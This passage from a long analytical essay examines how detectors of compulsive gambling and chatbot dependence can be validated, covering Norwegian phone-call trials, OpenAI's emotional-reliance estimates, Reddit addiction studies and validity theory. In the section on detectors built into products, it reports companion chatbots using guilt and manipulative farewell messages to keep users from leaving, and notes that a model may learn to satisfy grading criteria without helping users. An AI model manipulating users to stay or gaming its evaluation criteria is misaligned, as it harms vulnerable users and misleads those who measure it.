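If the assumptions hold, a model that ranks players correctly by their chance of self-exclusion also ranks them correctly by their chance of being compulsive, even if c is unknown, because multiplying by a constant doesn't change the order.

A false-positive rate requires more. The labelled cases give the sensitivity S, and the share of all players flagged, q, is easy to count. If p is the base rate, the false-positive rate is

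F = (q − pS) / (1 − p)

With S at 70% and q at 8.25%, as in the example, the same data are compatible with all of these results:

| Assumed base rate | False-positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.9% | 4% |
| 2% | 7.0% | 17% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 42% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 85% |

One way to estimate the base rate from the data is to assume that all players with the most extreme records are compulsive. Suppose 10% of these players have excluded themselves. Then c is 10%, and since 0.5% of all players have excluded themselves, the base rate is 5%. If only half of the players with these records are compulsive, c is 20% and the base rate is 2.5%. The estimate therefore depends on a judgement about who is compulsive, which is the kind of judgement the label was meant to replace.

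The assumption of an equal chance of self-exclusion is also false in at least one country. In the Swedish survey, people who had played online casino games had 3.8 times the odds of having excluded themselves, after Håkansson and Komzia adjusted for gambling problems and other characteristics. For online poker players, the odds were less than half those of other gamblers. Suppose casino and poker players are equally likely to be compulsive, but compulsive casino players exclude themselves three times as often as compulsive poker players. A model trained on self-exclusion will then give casino players three times the probability of being compulsive.

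More flexible methods let the chance of self-exclusion vary with the betting record, but researchers then have to know how it varies. They could estimate this by giving a questionnaire to a sample of players, but they would then be relying on self-report again.

### Whether flagged people come to harm

Researchers can also judge a detector by what later happens to the people it flags. If those people fall into debt, seek treatment or lose their homes more often than other players, the flag is informative, regardless of what they now say about themselves.

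*Online Problem Gambling* cites a study by Braverman and Shaffer that grouped 530 bwin sports bettors by their first month of play, and reports that 70% of one high-risk group later excluded themselves or closed their accounts. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because everyone in the study may have closed an account. Finkenwirth and colleagues describe what seems to be the same dataset as 176 people who closed their accounts over gambling problems and 354 who closed them for other reasons, which also makes 530. If it is the same dataset, the 70% is informative only if it counts people who gave gambling problems as their reason, who made up 33% of the whole sample.

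Predicting harm well is different from predicting compulsion, since a few unlucky bets can ruin a gambler who has little money but is in full control. A company's interventions can also make correct flags look false. If a phone call persuades a flagged customer to stop before he gets into debt, no harm is recorded.

### A randomised test of contacting big losers

Randomly choosing which customers to contact avoids that difficulty, because the customers left alone show what would have happened without contact. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 trial of this kind with customers of Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company. The researchers selected 3,009 people from the 0.5% of customers who had lost the most money over the previous year. They formed 1,003 groups of three, matched on sex, age and losses, and randomly assigned one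 member of each group to a phone call, one to a letter and one to no contact.

Callers told customers that they were among those who had lost the most, asked them to guess how much, and offered them the true figure. They encouraged customers to think about their gambling and helped those who wanted to set limits or take a break. The average call lasted six minutes. The main outcome was theoretical loss, which is the amount staked multiplied by the share the company keeps on average, so lucky and unlucky streaks do not affect it.

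*The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* gives the results after 12 weeks, and *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) gives the results after a year.

| Contact | Fall in theoretical loss, 12 weeks | Fall over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 29% | 30% |
| Letter | 15% | 13% |
| None | 3% | 7% |

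This is a large effect for a six-minute conversation. The 12-month figures may overstate it, because they cover only the 596 groups in which the call and the letter both reached the right person. People who answer the phone may differ from those who don't, and the group without contact was not selected this way. When the researchers compared everyone as originally assigned, the call still did better than no contact. They could not see bets placed with other companies, so they may have missed gambling that customers moved elsewhere.

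The French company's figures for its 29 players had no comparison group, and neither did a later Norsk Tipping study. Landauer reports that gambling fell in the 12 weeks after a call among the 57% of 4,752 customers who completed it. The drop was among the largest for customers newly rated as high-risk and among the smallest for those with a long-standing high-risk rating. The calls may work better when they come early, but recent spikes in gambling are also the most likely to subside by themselves.

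### What the trial leaves open

The 2017 trial did not measure problem severity, as Jonsson and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot show which customers were compulsive. Over 12 months, losses fell by 23 percentage points more after a call than without contact. If 20 of every 100 people reached were compulsive and everyone lost the same amount, the calls could have produced this average by cutting the other 80 people's losses by 29% without affecting the compulsive 20, or by stopping the compulsive 20 from gambling and cutting everyone else's losses by 4%.

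A customer who gambles less after a call from the gambling company may or may not have been a compulsive gambler. Science Norway's *Gamblers played and lost less after gaming company contacted them* reports that many customers did not know how much they had lost. If someone cuts back on hearing the figure, they were misinformed about their losses and have shown more control than one would expect of a compulsive gambler. But people who received a call were also more likely to lower their loss limits, and a limit can hold back a person who could not have stopped by willpower alone.

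In February 2026 a trial of phone calls to high-risk customers began at Norsk Rikstoto, the Norwegian horse-betting monopoly. According to the University of Bergen's *Effects of Proactive Call to Customers of Norsk Rikstoto*, it will randomly assign 195 customers to a call or a control condition, all of whom the company's algorithm has rated high-risk on at least five of the past 30 days. The trial can show whether calling these customers helps, but not whether the algorithm chose them well, because a call might help other customers just as much. To test the algorithm's choices, researchers would also have to call a random selection of unflagged customers and compare the benefit.

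When theoretical loss is the measure, every reduction also counts as a gain. A wealthy man who loves betting on football and bets a third less after an awkward call counts as a success, though he may just have lost some of his fun. Someone who was in control but had lost track of the cost may be grateful for the same call, so contacting him would be worthwhile even though flagging him as compulsive was a false positive.

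The harms of contact are harder to find in the results. A call could embarrass people or persuade them that they have less control than they do, as a short exercise about addiction did to Instagram users. Jonsson and colleagues report that more than 93% of participants were still customers a year later, so few can have been offended enough to leave. But Norsk Tipping has almost 80% of Norway's regulated gambling market, so a customer who resented the call had few other legal places to bet.

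## Detecting emotional dependence on AI chatbots

Unlike a gambling operator, a chatbot company has a record of what its customers write as well as what they do, and their messages may include things they have told nobody else. In October 2025, OpenAI used such conversations to estimate how many people were becoming too attached to ChatGPT. The reference standard is an expert's reading of a conversation, or a language model's attempt to apply the guidelines the experts use, but there is no accepted diagnosis for experts to look for.

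### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. For each area, OpenAI wrote a "taxonomy", a detailed guide to the signs of trouble in a conversation and to good and bad replies. The taxonomy for emotional reliance distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning use, such as possible signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT".

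The wording of the estimate is broader than the definition, since people can be strongly attached to a chatbot without neglecting anything. Neither mentions loss of control. A widower who happily talks to ChatGPT every evening might be counted as showing heightened attachment. A student who keeps deleting and reinstalling the app might not be, if he only uses it to invent stories. OpenAI doesn't claim to detect compulsion, so citing the 0.15% as a rate of chatbot addiction goes beyond what OpenAI claims.

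OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. In a footnote, it describes a trade-off between precision (another name for positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity), and accepts some false positives to achieve useful recall. OpenAI reports neither number. It also defines both for conversations, whereas the 0.15% is a share of users, so publishing the precision would still not show how many flagged users are dependent.

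If 0.15% is the share of users the system flagged, the system's false-positive rate can hardly be above 0.15%, though most of the flags could still be wrong. If OpenAI corrected the share for the system's errors, the result depends on a false-positive rate that is very hard to measure. Suppose the system flags 0.25% of users and detects 80% of those who are dependent. The corrected estimate is then 0.15% if the false-positive rate is 0.13%, but 0.25% if the rate is 0.05%, and 0.06% if it is 0.20%. To tell a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.20%, reviewers would need roughly 10,000 users whom they knew not to be dependent. The system would wrongly flag about 5 of them at the lower rate and 20 at the higher.

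Heavy users also give the system more chances to make a mistake. Suppose one flagged message is enough to count a user as dependent for that week, and the system wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. Someone who sends 50 messages a week has a 0.05% chance of a false flag, and someone who sends 1,000 has a 1% chance. A heavy user who isn't dependent would be 20 times as likely as an occasional user to be wrongly counted as dependent, even if the system were equally accurate on every message.

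The published rates suggest that most flagged users may have sent more than one flagged message. If the flagged users are the people who sent the flagged messages, their average number of flagged messages is a fifth of the average user's total messages. If the average user sends 20 messages a week, that would be four flagged messages per flagged user. However, a few very attached people could account for most of the flagged messages.

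A conversation also contains less than a clinician could find out by asking. OpenAI's definition includes harm to relationships and obligations, but a reader learns about such harm only if the user mentions it. Someone who chats until four every morning may never mention that he is losing his job. Someone else may type a dozen declarations of love that belong to a character in a romance she is writing with ChatGPT's help. Dependence develops over weeks, so a single conversation may not show it. In separate work on recognising context, OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be scattered across many messages, but that work focuses on self-harm and harm to others.

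### What the clinicians agreed about

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors supported OpenAI's research, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the models' replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from the updated GPT-5 and earlier models. In difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance, they found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

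The experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, which is a separate judgement from whether the user was dependent. The range covers mental health, suicide and emotional reliance together. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says he would rather talk to AIs than to real people. The recommended reply is friendly, tells him the model is there to add to what people give him, and asks what makes talking to AIs easier. Two clinicians could both approve of this reply even if one thought the user was isolated and dependent and the other thought he had just quarrelled with his brother. They could also agree that he was dependent but disagree about whether the reply was too preachy.

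The agreement of 71 to 77% does not appear to be corrected for chance either. If clinicians approve half of the replies, two who graded at random would agree 50% of the time, so the reported agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they approve 80%, chance agreement is 68% and kappa is only 0.09 to 0.28.

A second test of replies used a language model as the grader. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 50.7% of the emotional reliance cases and the October version in 97.6%. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already reported meaningful improvements in how GPT-5 avoided unhealthy reliance. The low August score is consistent with this, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. But a chatbot that treated every user as dependent might also score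 well, because the test consists of conversations chosen for signs of reliance.

To estimate how often the system misclassifies users, researchers would need a separate judgement about the same people. A March 2025 trial by Fang and colleagues collected suitable data. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction*, it included 981 participants and more than 300,000 conversations, and measured dependence on AI and problematic use. Researchers could run a classifier on such conversations and compare its flags with the participants' scores. But at OpenAI's estimated rate, only one or two people in a group of 981 would show heightened attachment in a given week. Researchers would need about 67,000 users to find 100 such people.

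### People who say they cannot stop

Researchers can get around rarity by starting with people who say they have a problem. For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched Reddit for posts about AI addiction written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. They collected 794 posts and comments from 14 forums and kept the 334 in which people described their own addictive use.

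Three coders with backgrounds in computer science read the entries and recorded which symptoms each one mentioned. The coders worked mainly from six components of behavioural addiction proposed by Mark Griffiths, which correspond to the six symptoms on the Bergen scale for Instagram. Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom.

| Symptom | Entries | Share of all 334 |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot dominates thoughts or behaviour | 109 | 33% |
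| Conflict with other activities | 63 | 19% |
| Difficulty managing emotions | 47 | 14% |
| Inability to cut down | 45 | 13% |
| Distress when unable to use it | 38 | 11% |
| Use that changes mood | 28 | 8% |

Inability to cut down comes closest to compulsion, and only 13% of the entries mention it. The true share among these users may be much higher, because someone writing a Reddit post may leave out a failed attempt to stop when nobody asks about it.

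Some accounts are hard to explain as enthusiasm. One user keeps deleting the app and downloading it again, and describes physical chest pain when doing anything else. If the account is honest, that person's control is probably impaired. Others have sought help, which takes more effort than posting. *Accros à ChatGPT ou Claude, ils rejoignent des groupes de parole* (Golberg, 2026) reports that chatbot users who can no longer stop are joining Zoom meetings modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous.

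In UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, Shen describes the Reddit study as the first to "make a strong case for AI addiction". The study is good evidence that some people have serious trouble with chatbots, but weaker evidence of a distinct addiction. The researchers searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", and people sometimes call themselves addicted without having lost control. The coders also started from a list of addiction symptoms, so it isn't surprising that the symptoms they found resemble those of other addictions.

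The coders' agreement has the same limit as that of OpenAI's clinicians. Their kappa was 0.69 on a trial sample, where many disagreements concerned posts about AI addiction in general. It rose to 0.78 on a new sample after they restricted the study to personal accounts. The coders could agree on what a post said, but they never met the people who wrote the posts, so their agreement does not show whether those people were dependent on a chatbot.

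A detector could be very accurate for emotional attachment and still miss most compulsive use. Shen and colleagues assigned 224 entries to three types of addiction: 125 mainly involved role-play in fictional worlds, 86 involved the chatbot as a friend or partner, and 13 involved endless questions and answers. OpenAI's category fits the second type best. Someone who spends whole days directing invented characters may feel no attachment to the model, and someone who can't stop asking it about history may show no emotion at all. The types overlap, and many of these people used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, so the proportions among ChatGPT users may be quite different.

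### Whether there is a distinct addiction

A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, is more sceptical than the Reddit study. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the review examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found that they did not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. People's involvement varied widely, and there was no single path from warm feelings to a disorder.

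The reviewers use "attachment" more strictly than OpenAI does. In attachment theory, a person wants to stay near the attachment figure, turns to it when distressed, uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from it. Liking a chatbot or using it often is not enough to count as attachment, and relying on it for comfort is not automatically a disorder. The reviewers consider use problematic when a person loses control, lets the habit crowd out other priorities, or continues despite harm. The distinction matters in one of the 12 studies, a survey of student users of the companion app Replika, where 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. A lonely person who finds comfort in Replika may depend on it in an ordinary sense without having lost control.

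The review is not exhaustive, two of its 12 studies were preprints, and the records of the original search were lost, so the team had to check every source against published records. It also covers work only up to 2025, before the Reddit study came out. Its conclusion that the evidence is insufficient does not rule out that some people cannot stop. Even if the Reddit accounts are accurate, they might not establish a separate disorder, since some of these people may have depression or a long-standing habit of excessive daydreaming that the chatbot made worse. Shen and colleagues found such daydreaming in 22 of the role-play accounts.

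*People are not becoming “AIholic”* takes the sceptical argument further and compares talk of "ChatGPT addiction" with earlier panics about new technology. It warns against treating intensive or habitual use as addictive without convincing evidence of harm and impaired control. The Reddit study offers some evidence of both, from people who chose to write about them. This evidence justifies looking for more cases but does not show how common they are.

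### Questionnaires for chatbot dependence

Questionnaires could provide the missing judgement about individual users, and researchers have produced them quickly. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* counts at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction alone, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* reports that some researchers apply the DSM-5 criteria for behavioural addictions to generative AI, while others adapt criteria for problematic use of the internet, social media and games.

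Most of the validation concerns how the items relate to one another. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, developed a 20-item scale for Chinese college students. They drew on theories of problematic internet use and on qualitative interviews to define dependence. Using factor analysis, which groups items by how similarly people answer them, they found four dimensions: uncontrollability, withdrawal, changes in mood, and negative impacts. They found the same four dimensions in a second sample of students.

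The interviews helped the researchers decide what to ask about, whereas a clinical interview establishes whether a respondent has the condition. Factor analysis cannot replace the clinical interview. If students who say they lack control also tend to say they feel uneasy without the chatbot, the items will form clear groups whether or not those students could stop.

*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* uses a scale for adolescents adapted from a measure of craving in close personal relationships. The researchers replaced references to romantic partners with references to AI and revised items that still sounded too romantic. The satirical friend addiction scale did the reverse, replacing a technology with friends. The adaptation may be sensible, because some people do treat chatbots as partners. Five experts rated the revised items,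 and for each item at least four found it relevant, but their agreement does not show that any particular adolescent is dependent.

The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale produces no false positives because it does not classify anyone as dependent. It has eight items, each scored from 1 to 7, covering problems such as excessive trust in the chatbot's answers and difficulty functioning without it. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* notes that the scale has no clinical cutoff and treats the score as a matter of degree. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* goes further and interprets the scores as a degree of reliance, not as evidence of addiction or problematic use. This is a reasonable way to study what accompanies heavy reliance, but it does not help a company decide which users to warn. A company that adds its own cutoff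 would itself be deciding who counts as dependent.

### When the detector is part of the product

A company that detects dependence on its own chatbot can change both the behaviour and how it is measured. OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to train the model and to track its performance. By its estimate, the October update reduced the share of undesirable replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80% in real traffic. Some of that reduction could come from the model learning to meet the written criteria without helping users any more than before. The clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers, which is a useful check because people did the grading. But the two percentages can't be compared directly, because the clinicians' comparison was with GPT-4o instead of the previous GPT-5 and used unusually difficult conversations.

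The new replies may also change what users write. Suppose the system flags 1,500 of a million users because they tell ChatGPT that they love it. After the update, ChatGPT responds by encouraging them to see their friends, and 500 of them stop saying it but talk to the chatbot for as long as before. The flagged share falls from 0.15% to 0.10%, although nobody has become less dependent. The share would also fall if the replies had worked and those 500 people were spending their evenings with friends, so the company would need evidence from outside the conversations to distinguish the two cases.

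Companies may also have a financial reason to keep people talking. Harvard's D3 Institute notes that many consumer AI apps make money from engagement, and describes an audit of five major companion platforms. All five used emotionally manipulative tactics when users signalled they were about to leave, such as making them feel guilty or suggesting they were not free to go. According to UBC News, Character.AI warns users who try to delete their accounts that they will lose "the love we shared".

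Such messages make failed attempts to leave harder to interpret. A user who says goodbye and stays for another hour may be unable to stop, or may be responding to pressure that would keep many people there for a while. Both may be true, since people with weak self-control are probably easier to keep. But if a company changed its farewell message and more users stayed, a detector that counted aborted goodbyes would show more dependence, even if the users and their self-control were the same.

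### China's rules

China has imposed legal duties on companies that offer humanlike chatbots. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* describes interim measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published on 10 April 2026. They took effect on 15 July. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the growing risks of these services, alongside cybersecurity and information security.

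The need for a detector is clearest in Article 13. According to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, providers must promptly identify security risks that users face and respond to them. If the risk is dependence, a provider has to decide which users are dependent before it can respond, and it faces the same difficulties as OpenAI.

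Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the measures hold providers liable if they fail to comply. This liability could encourage providers to flag too many people. If a regulator penalises a company for overlooking a user in trouble but not for sending an unnecessary warning, the company can protect itself by warning almost everyone. French gambling operators have a similar incentive because they can be fined for missing excessive gamblers. Unnecessary warnings about dependence can be harmful, because people who read about addiction may start to feel less in control.

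According to Digital Policy Alert, Article 19 requires providers to offer users a convenient way to exit the service. Providers don't need to detect who needs an easy exit, because offering one to everyone does contented users no harm. Easy exits would also make failed attempts to leave more informative. If someone deletes an app that lets people leave at once and still comes back every night, the company's farewell message can't be the reason.

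## Whether a compulsion detector can be validated or only calibrated

A company or researcher can calibrate a detector by tuning it to agree with almost any label, such as a diagnosis, a PGSI score or a self-exclusion. Validating the detector means showing that it tracks compulsion itself, and psychologists and philosophers disagree about what would show this.

Clara is 31 and plays an online game for 40 hours a week. She thinks about it most of the day, feels low when she can't play, wants to play more and more, has dropped her other hobbies, and plays to escape bad moods. These are five of the nine DSM-5 signs of internet gaming disorder, so a questionnaire flags her. She works part-time, pays her rent and says this is the life she wants. Whether the flag is a false positive depends on what the questionnaire should measure.

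### An attribute that causes the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, say that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A gaming questionnaire would be valid if people differ in their control over gaming and those differences cause them to answer differently. On this view, researchers should spend less time correlating the questionnaire with other measures and more time studying how the attribute produces a score. On an item about failed attempts to stop, for example, a failed attempt affects the score only if the player remembers it, counts it as an attempt, and is willing to admit it.

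Taken literally, Borsboom's definition of validity is easy to satisfy. Impaired control makes some people play longer, so a simple count of hours would be valid to that extent, even though it would also flag contented enthusiasts. Borsboom treats how well a test measures something as a separate question from validity, so a valid detector can have a high false-positive rate.

To study how impaired control affects questionnaire answers, researchers need a theory of impaired control and a way to observe it without the questionnaire. They have mainly tried to observe it with laboratory tasks. One such task, outcome devaluation, tests for habits. People learn to press keys for rewards, the researchers make one reward worthless, and anyone who keeps pressing for it seems to be acting out of habit. If compulsion is a habit that no longer responds to its results, as some addiction theories hold,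 this task should come close to testing for compulsion directly.

The task has not worked well in people. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2009 experiment in which people trained for three days kept pressing for a food after eating their fill of it, while people trained for one day did not. Three later studies failed to replicate this result. One of them, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reports five experiments from 2011 to 2016 that all failed to create habits through training.

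Vázquez-Millán and colleagues repeated the task with money instead of food and told 107 students that one of the two outcomes would now cost them money. A statistical model put 36 students in a group that changed their behaviour much less than the other 71, which researchers would normally interpret as habit. But these 36 also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the others did, so some of them had probably misunderstood the change and were still trying to win. More training should also make habits more likely, yet the group included 24 of the 55 students trained for one day and only 12 of the 52 trained for three days.

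The researchers had not planned the analysis of the ratings in advance, and misunderstanding is unlikely to explain every case. Still, the task classed people as acting out of habit when they may simply have wanted the reward, which is the same error that worries critics of gaming questionnaires.

*Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* counts 11 devaluation tests in people who use drugs, eight of which went against the habit theory. The paper argues that people with addictions choose the drug deliberately, especially when they feel bad. If that is right, a detector based on habit would miss many of them.

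Another task, the two-step task, measures planning. The player chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally leads to the other option's. If a choice leads to the unusual stage and the player wins there, someone who plans will switch options next time, because the other option usually leads to that stage, while someone who merely repeats rewarded choices will stay with the same option. In a sample of 1,413 people, *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control* found that weaker planning was associated with higher scores on questionnaires about obsessive-compulsive disorder, eating disorders and alcohol addiction.

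The link between compulsivity and weaker planning is promising because it suggests a common element in quite different problems, but the association is weak. *Compulsivity is linked to reduced adolescent development of goal-directed control* reports correlations of −0.11 and −0.18 between the two on two occasions, so compulsivity accounted for only about 1% and 3% of the variation in planning.

Part of the weakness comes from the task's test-retest reliability, which is how closely people's scores on two occasions agree. *Using smartphones to optimise and scale-up the assessment of model-based planning* cites one set of estimates from 0.14 to 0.40 and another from −0.10 to 0.91, with a median of 0.45, depending on how researchers analysed the data. Random error shrinks an observed correlation to

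observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the task × reliability of the questionnaire)

If the task's reliability is 0.45 and the questionnaire's is 0.90, an observed correlation of −0.18 corresponds to a true correlation of −0.28. Noise alone therefore does not explain why the two measures are so weakly correlated.

Tasks that require people to hold back a response are slightly more reliable. In the stop-signal task, people must cancel a key press they have already begun, and in the Stroop task they name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. *Naturalistic assessments across the lifespan* reports reliabilities of 0.53 for both when people did them outside the laboratory. A newer test in *Leveraging technology to probe mechanisms of psychopathology* reached 0.48 to 0.62 over about a week. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites human studies that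 found good reliability, but concludes that such tasks tend to give inconsistent results when repeated. Psychologists designed many of these tasks to produce the same effect in everyone, so there is little stable difference between people to measure.

A reliability of about 0.5 may be enough for comparing large groups but is poor for judging one person. Suppose a clinic flags the 5% of people with the worst scores. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5 with scores a week later, only about a quarter of those people would be in the worst 5% again.

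The tasks may also measure the wrong kind of control. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* found that stop-signal scores were largely independent of questionnaire scores, and suggests that a task captures a moment while a questionnaire covers weeks. *Recent advances in understanding how compulsivity is related to behavioural addictions* notes that most tasks are also generic, so Clara might be excellent at cancelling a key press and still be unable to log off. Nobody can yet validate a compulsion detector in the way Borsboom and colleagues require, though a better theory of control could change that.

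### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wrote for psychologists who have no adequate standard to check a test against. They hold that an attribute such as anxiety gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of laws that connect it to other attributes and to things people can observe. Researchers use the network to predict how people with high and low scores will differ, and each successful prediction supports both the test and the theory.

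Cronbach and Meehl give an example involving "compulsive rigidity". A psychologist checks whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid by comparing the results with a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl see no reason to treat straightening the blotter as the standard and counting the dots as the test, since each is a small sample of how the patient behaves. By the same reasoning, the questionnaire and the clinicians are two fallible measures that disagreed about the 22 Korean pupils whom only the questionnaire flagged, and only further evidence could show whether those pupils were false positives.

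A test can even replace the standard that first supported it, as Cronbach and Meehl illustrate with the thermometer. People originally judged heat by touch, and they trusted a mercury column only because it roughly matched what they felt. But observers agreed more about the column than about their sensations, and its readings showed more regular patterns, such as nearly constant melting points, so touch stopped being the standard.

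The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang tells that story in much more detail in *Inventing Temperature*. NYU's notes on the book quote Edmond Halley's complaint, from 1693, that each workman graduated thermometers by his own private standard. Makers needed fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, but they had to establish that water always boils at the same temperature before they had a trustworthy thermometer. Chang's figures in NYU's notes show that thermometers with the same readings at the fixed points still gave different readings in between.

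| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C |
| 25 °C | 22 °C | 5 °C |
| 50 °C | 44 °C | 26 °C |
| 75 °C | 70 °C | 57 °C |
| 100 °C | 100 °C | 100 °C |

The best thermometer liquid would be the one that expands evenly as temperature rises, but finding it seems to require knowing the temperature already. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress by testing whether thermometers of the same type still agreed when he varied how they were built. Air thermometers did best. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that this was not a final proof, because someone could always vary another detail. Regnault eventually had to judge the agreement good enough. Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration, in which, as The HPS Podcast puts it, inquirers start from an imperfect position and use their results to correct it.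 William Thomson later sought a concept of temperature that did not depend on any particular thermometer.

Detectors of compulsion do poorly on Regnault's test. Two Chinese psychiatrists disagreed about 24 of 200 students, even though they heard the same interviews and applied the same criteria. Laboratory tasks look slightly more promising. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* (Friedel, Koch and colleagues, 2014) noted that nobody had directly checked whether the devaluation and two-step tasks measure the same thing, and *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* now reports that people's scores on the two kinds of task are correlated.

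Agreement between measures can also mislead. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics preferred other methods. According to NYU's notes, Chang thinks each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Even so, they relied on different physical processes, such as the cooling of an object and the expansion of air. Agreement between two gaming questionnaires is weaker evidence, because both rely on the same player's account of herself.

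The clear cases, such as someone who bets once a year and someone who keeps stealing to gamble, are roughly equivalent to a thermometer's fixed points, but compulsion lacks equally firm regularities in between. A useful law might be that people with higher scores fail more often when they sincerely try to stop, or that they have to be paid more to stay away from the game for a month. Such laws would be statistical and, unlike the expansion of mercury, might shift as the game changed or as players read about addiction.

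Still, research on the two-step task looks like an early round of iteration. Researchers started with existing diagnoses, found that poor planning was associated with compulsive symptoms across several of them, and began to study compulsivity as a dimension in its own right. *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity*, a follow-up with 110 people, again found the association with compulsivity, but none with obsessional thoughts or general distress. The result for compulsivity was only just significant, so the new concept is far from secure.

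Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow the full programme Cronbach and Meehl advised, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. The programme also requires researchers to agree on what the concept covers. Cronbach and Meehl warn that if one person uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test works and the other that it doesn't. Researchers who disagree about whether a willing addict is compulsive would likewise disagree about a detector that flags him.

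Even a successful network would not produce a false-positive rate. Cronbach and Meehl think that a single coefficient can rarely express a test's validity, and that researchers can often only set limits on how far the scores reflect the attribute. Similarly, a thermometer can show that a child's temperature is 37.9 °C, but doctors had to decide where fever begins.

### Harmful dysfunction

Jerome Wakefield's 1992 account of mental disorder is meant to separate disorders from other conditions. Under this account, a condition is a disorder only if some mechanism in the person fails to do what it evolved to do and this failure harms the person by the standards of their society. This excludes harmless failures and suffering that comes from mechanisms working as they should.

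This lets Wakefield find false positives that comparison with a diagnostic manual could not reveal, because the manual's own criteria produce them. Grief is his best-known example. DSM-5 removed a rule that had excluded most recently bereaved people from a diagnosis of major depression, so a widow with two weeks of intense sadness, poor sleep and little appetite can now qualify. If her sadness is a normal response to loss, she is a false positive even though her psychiatrist applied the criteria correctly.

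Wakefield makes the same complaint about addiction. The previous manual required three of seven signs for substance dependence, whereas DSM-5 requires two of eleven for a substance use disorder. More signs and a lower threshold make it easier for someone with nothing wrong to qualify. DSM-5's general definition of a mental disorder also refers to dysfunction, so he can argue that its addiction criteria are inconsistent with its own definition. The equivalent question about gaming is whether playing to escape a bad mood involves the failure of any mechanism.

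What counts as harm depends partly on values, so part of a detector's error rate does too. Suppose a mechanism of self-control has failed in 50 of 1,000 players, and a detector flags all 50 plus ten others. Of the 50, 30 are harmed if harm means losing a job or failing at school, and 45 are if it also includes losing touch with friends. If compulsion requires both failed self-control and harm, the detector has 30 false positives under the first definition of harm and 15 under the second.

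| What counts as harm | Cases | False positives | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a job or failing at school | 30 | 30 | 3.1% |
| Also losing touch with friends | 45 | 15 | 1.6% |

The ten players without a dysfunction are false positives in both rows. If Wakefield is right, researchers could in principle identify those ten scientifically, and only the remaining errors depend on what a society considers harmful.

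*Functional Indeterminacy, Addiction, and the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis* challenges this division. It argues that the same trait can be both an advantage and a disadvantage in natural selection, so the evidence may support several descriptions of what the trait is for. Choosing among them then involves values, and this may apply to some cases of addiction. Imagine that a tendency to keep searching for unpredictable rewards helped our ancestors find food but sometimes made them search for too long. In a gamer who can't log off, the tendency is working if its function is to keep people searching, but it has failed if its function is to keep them searching only while the search is worthwhile. Even a complete set of facts about evolution could leave both descriptions open.

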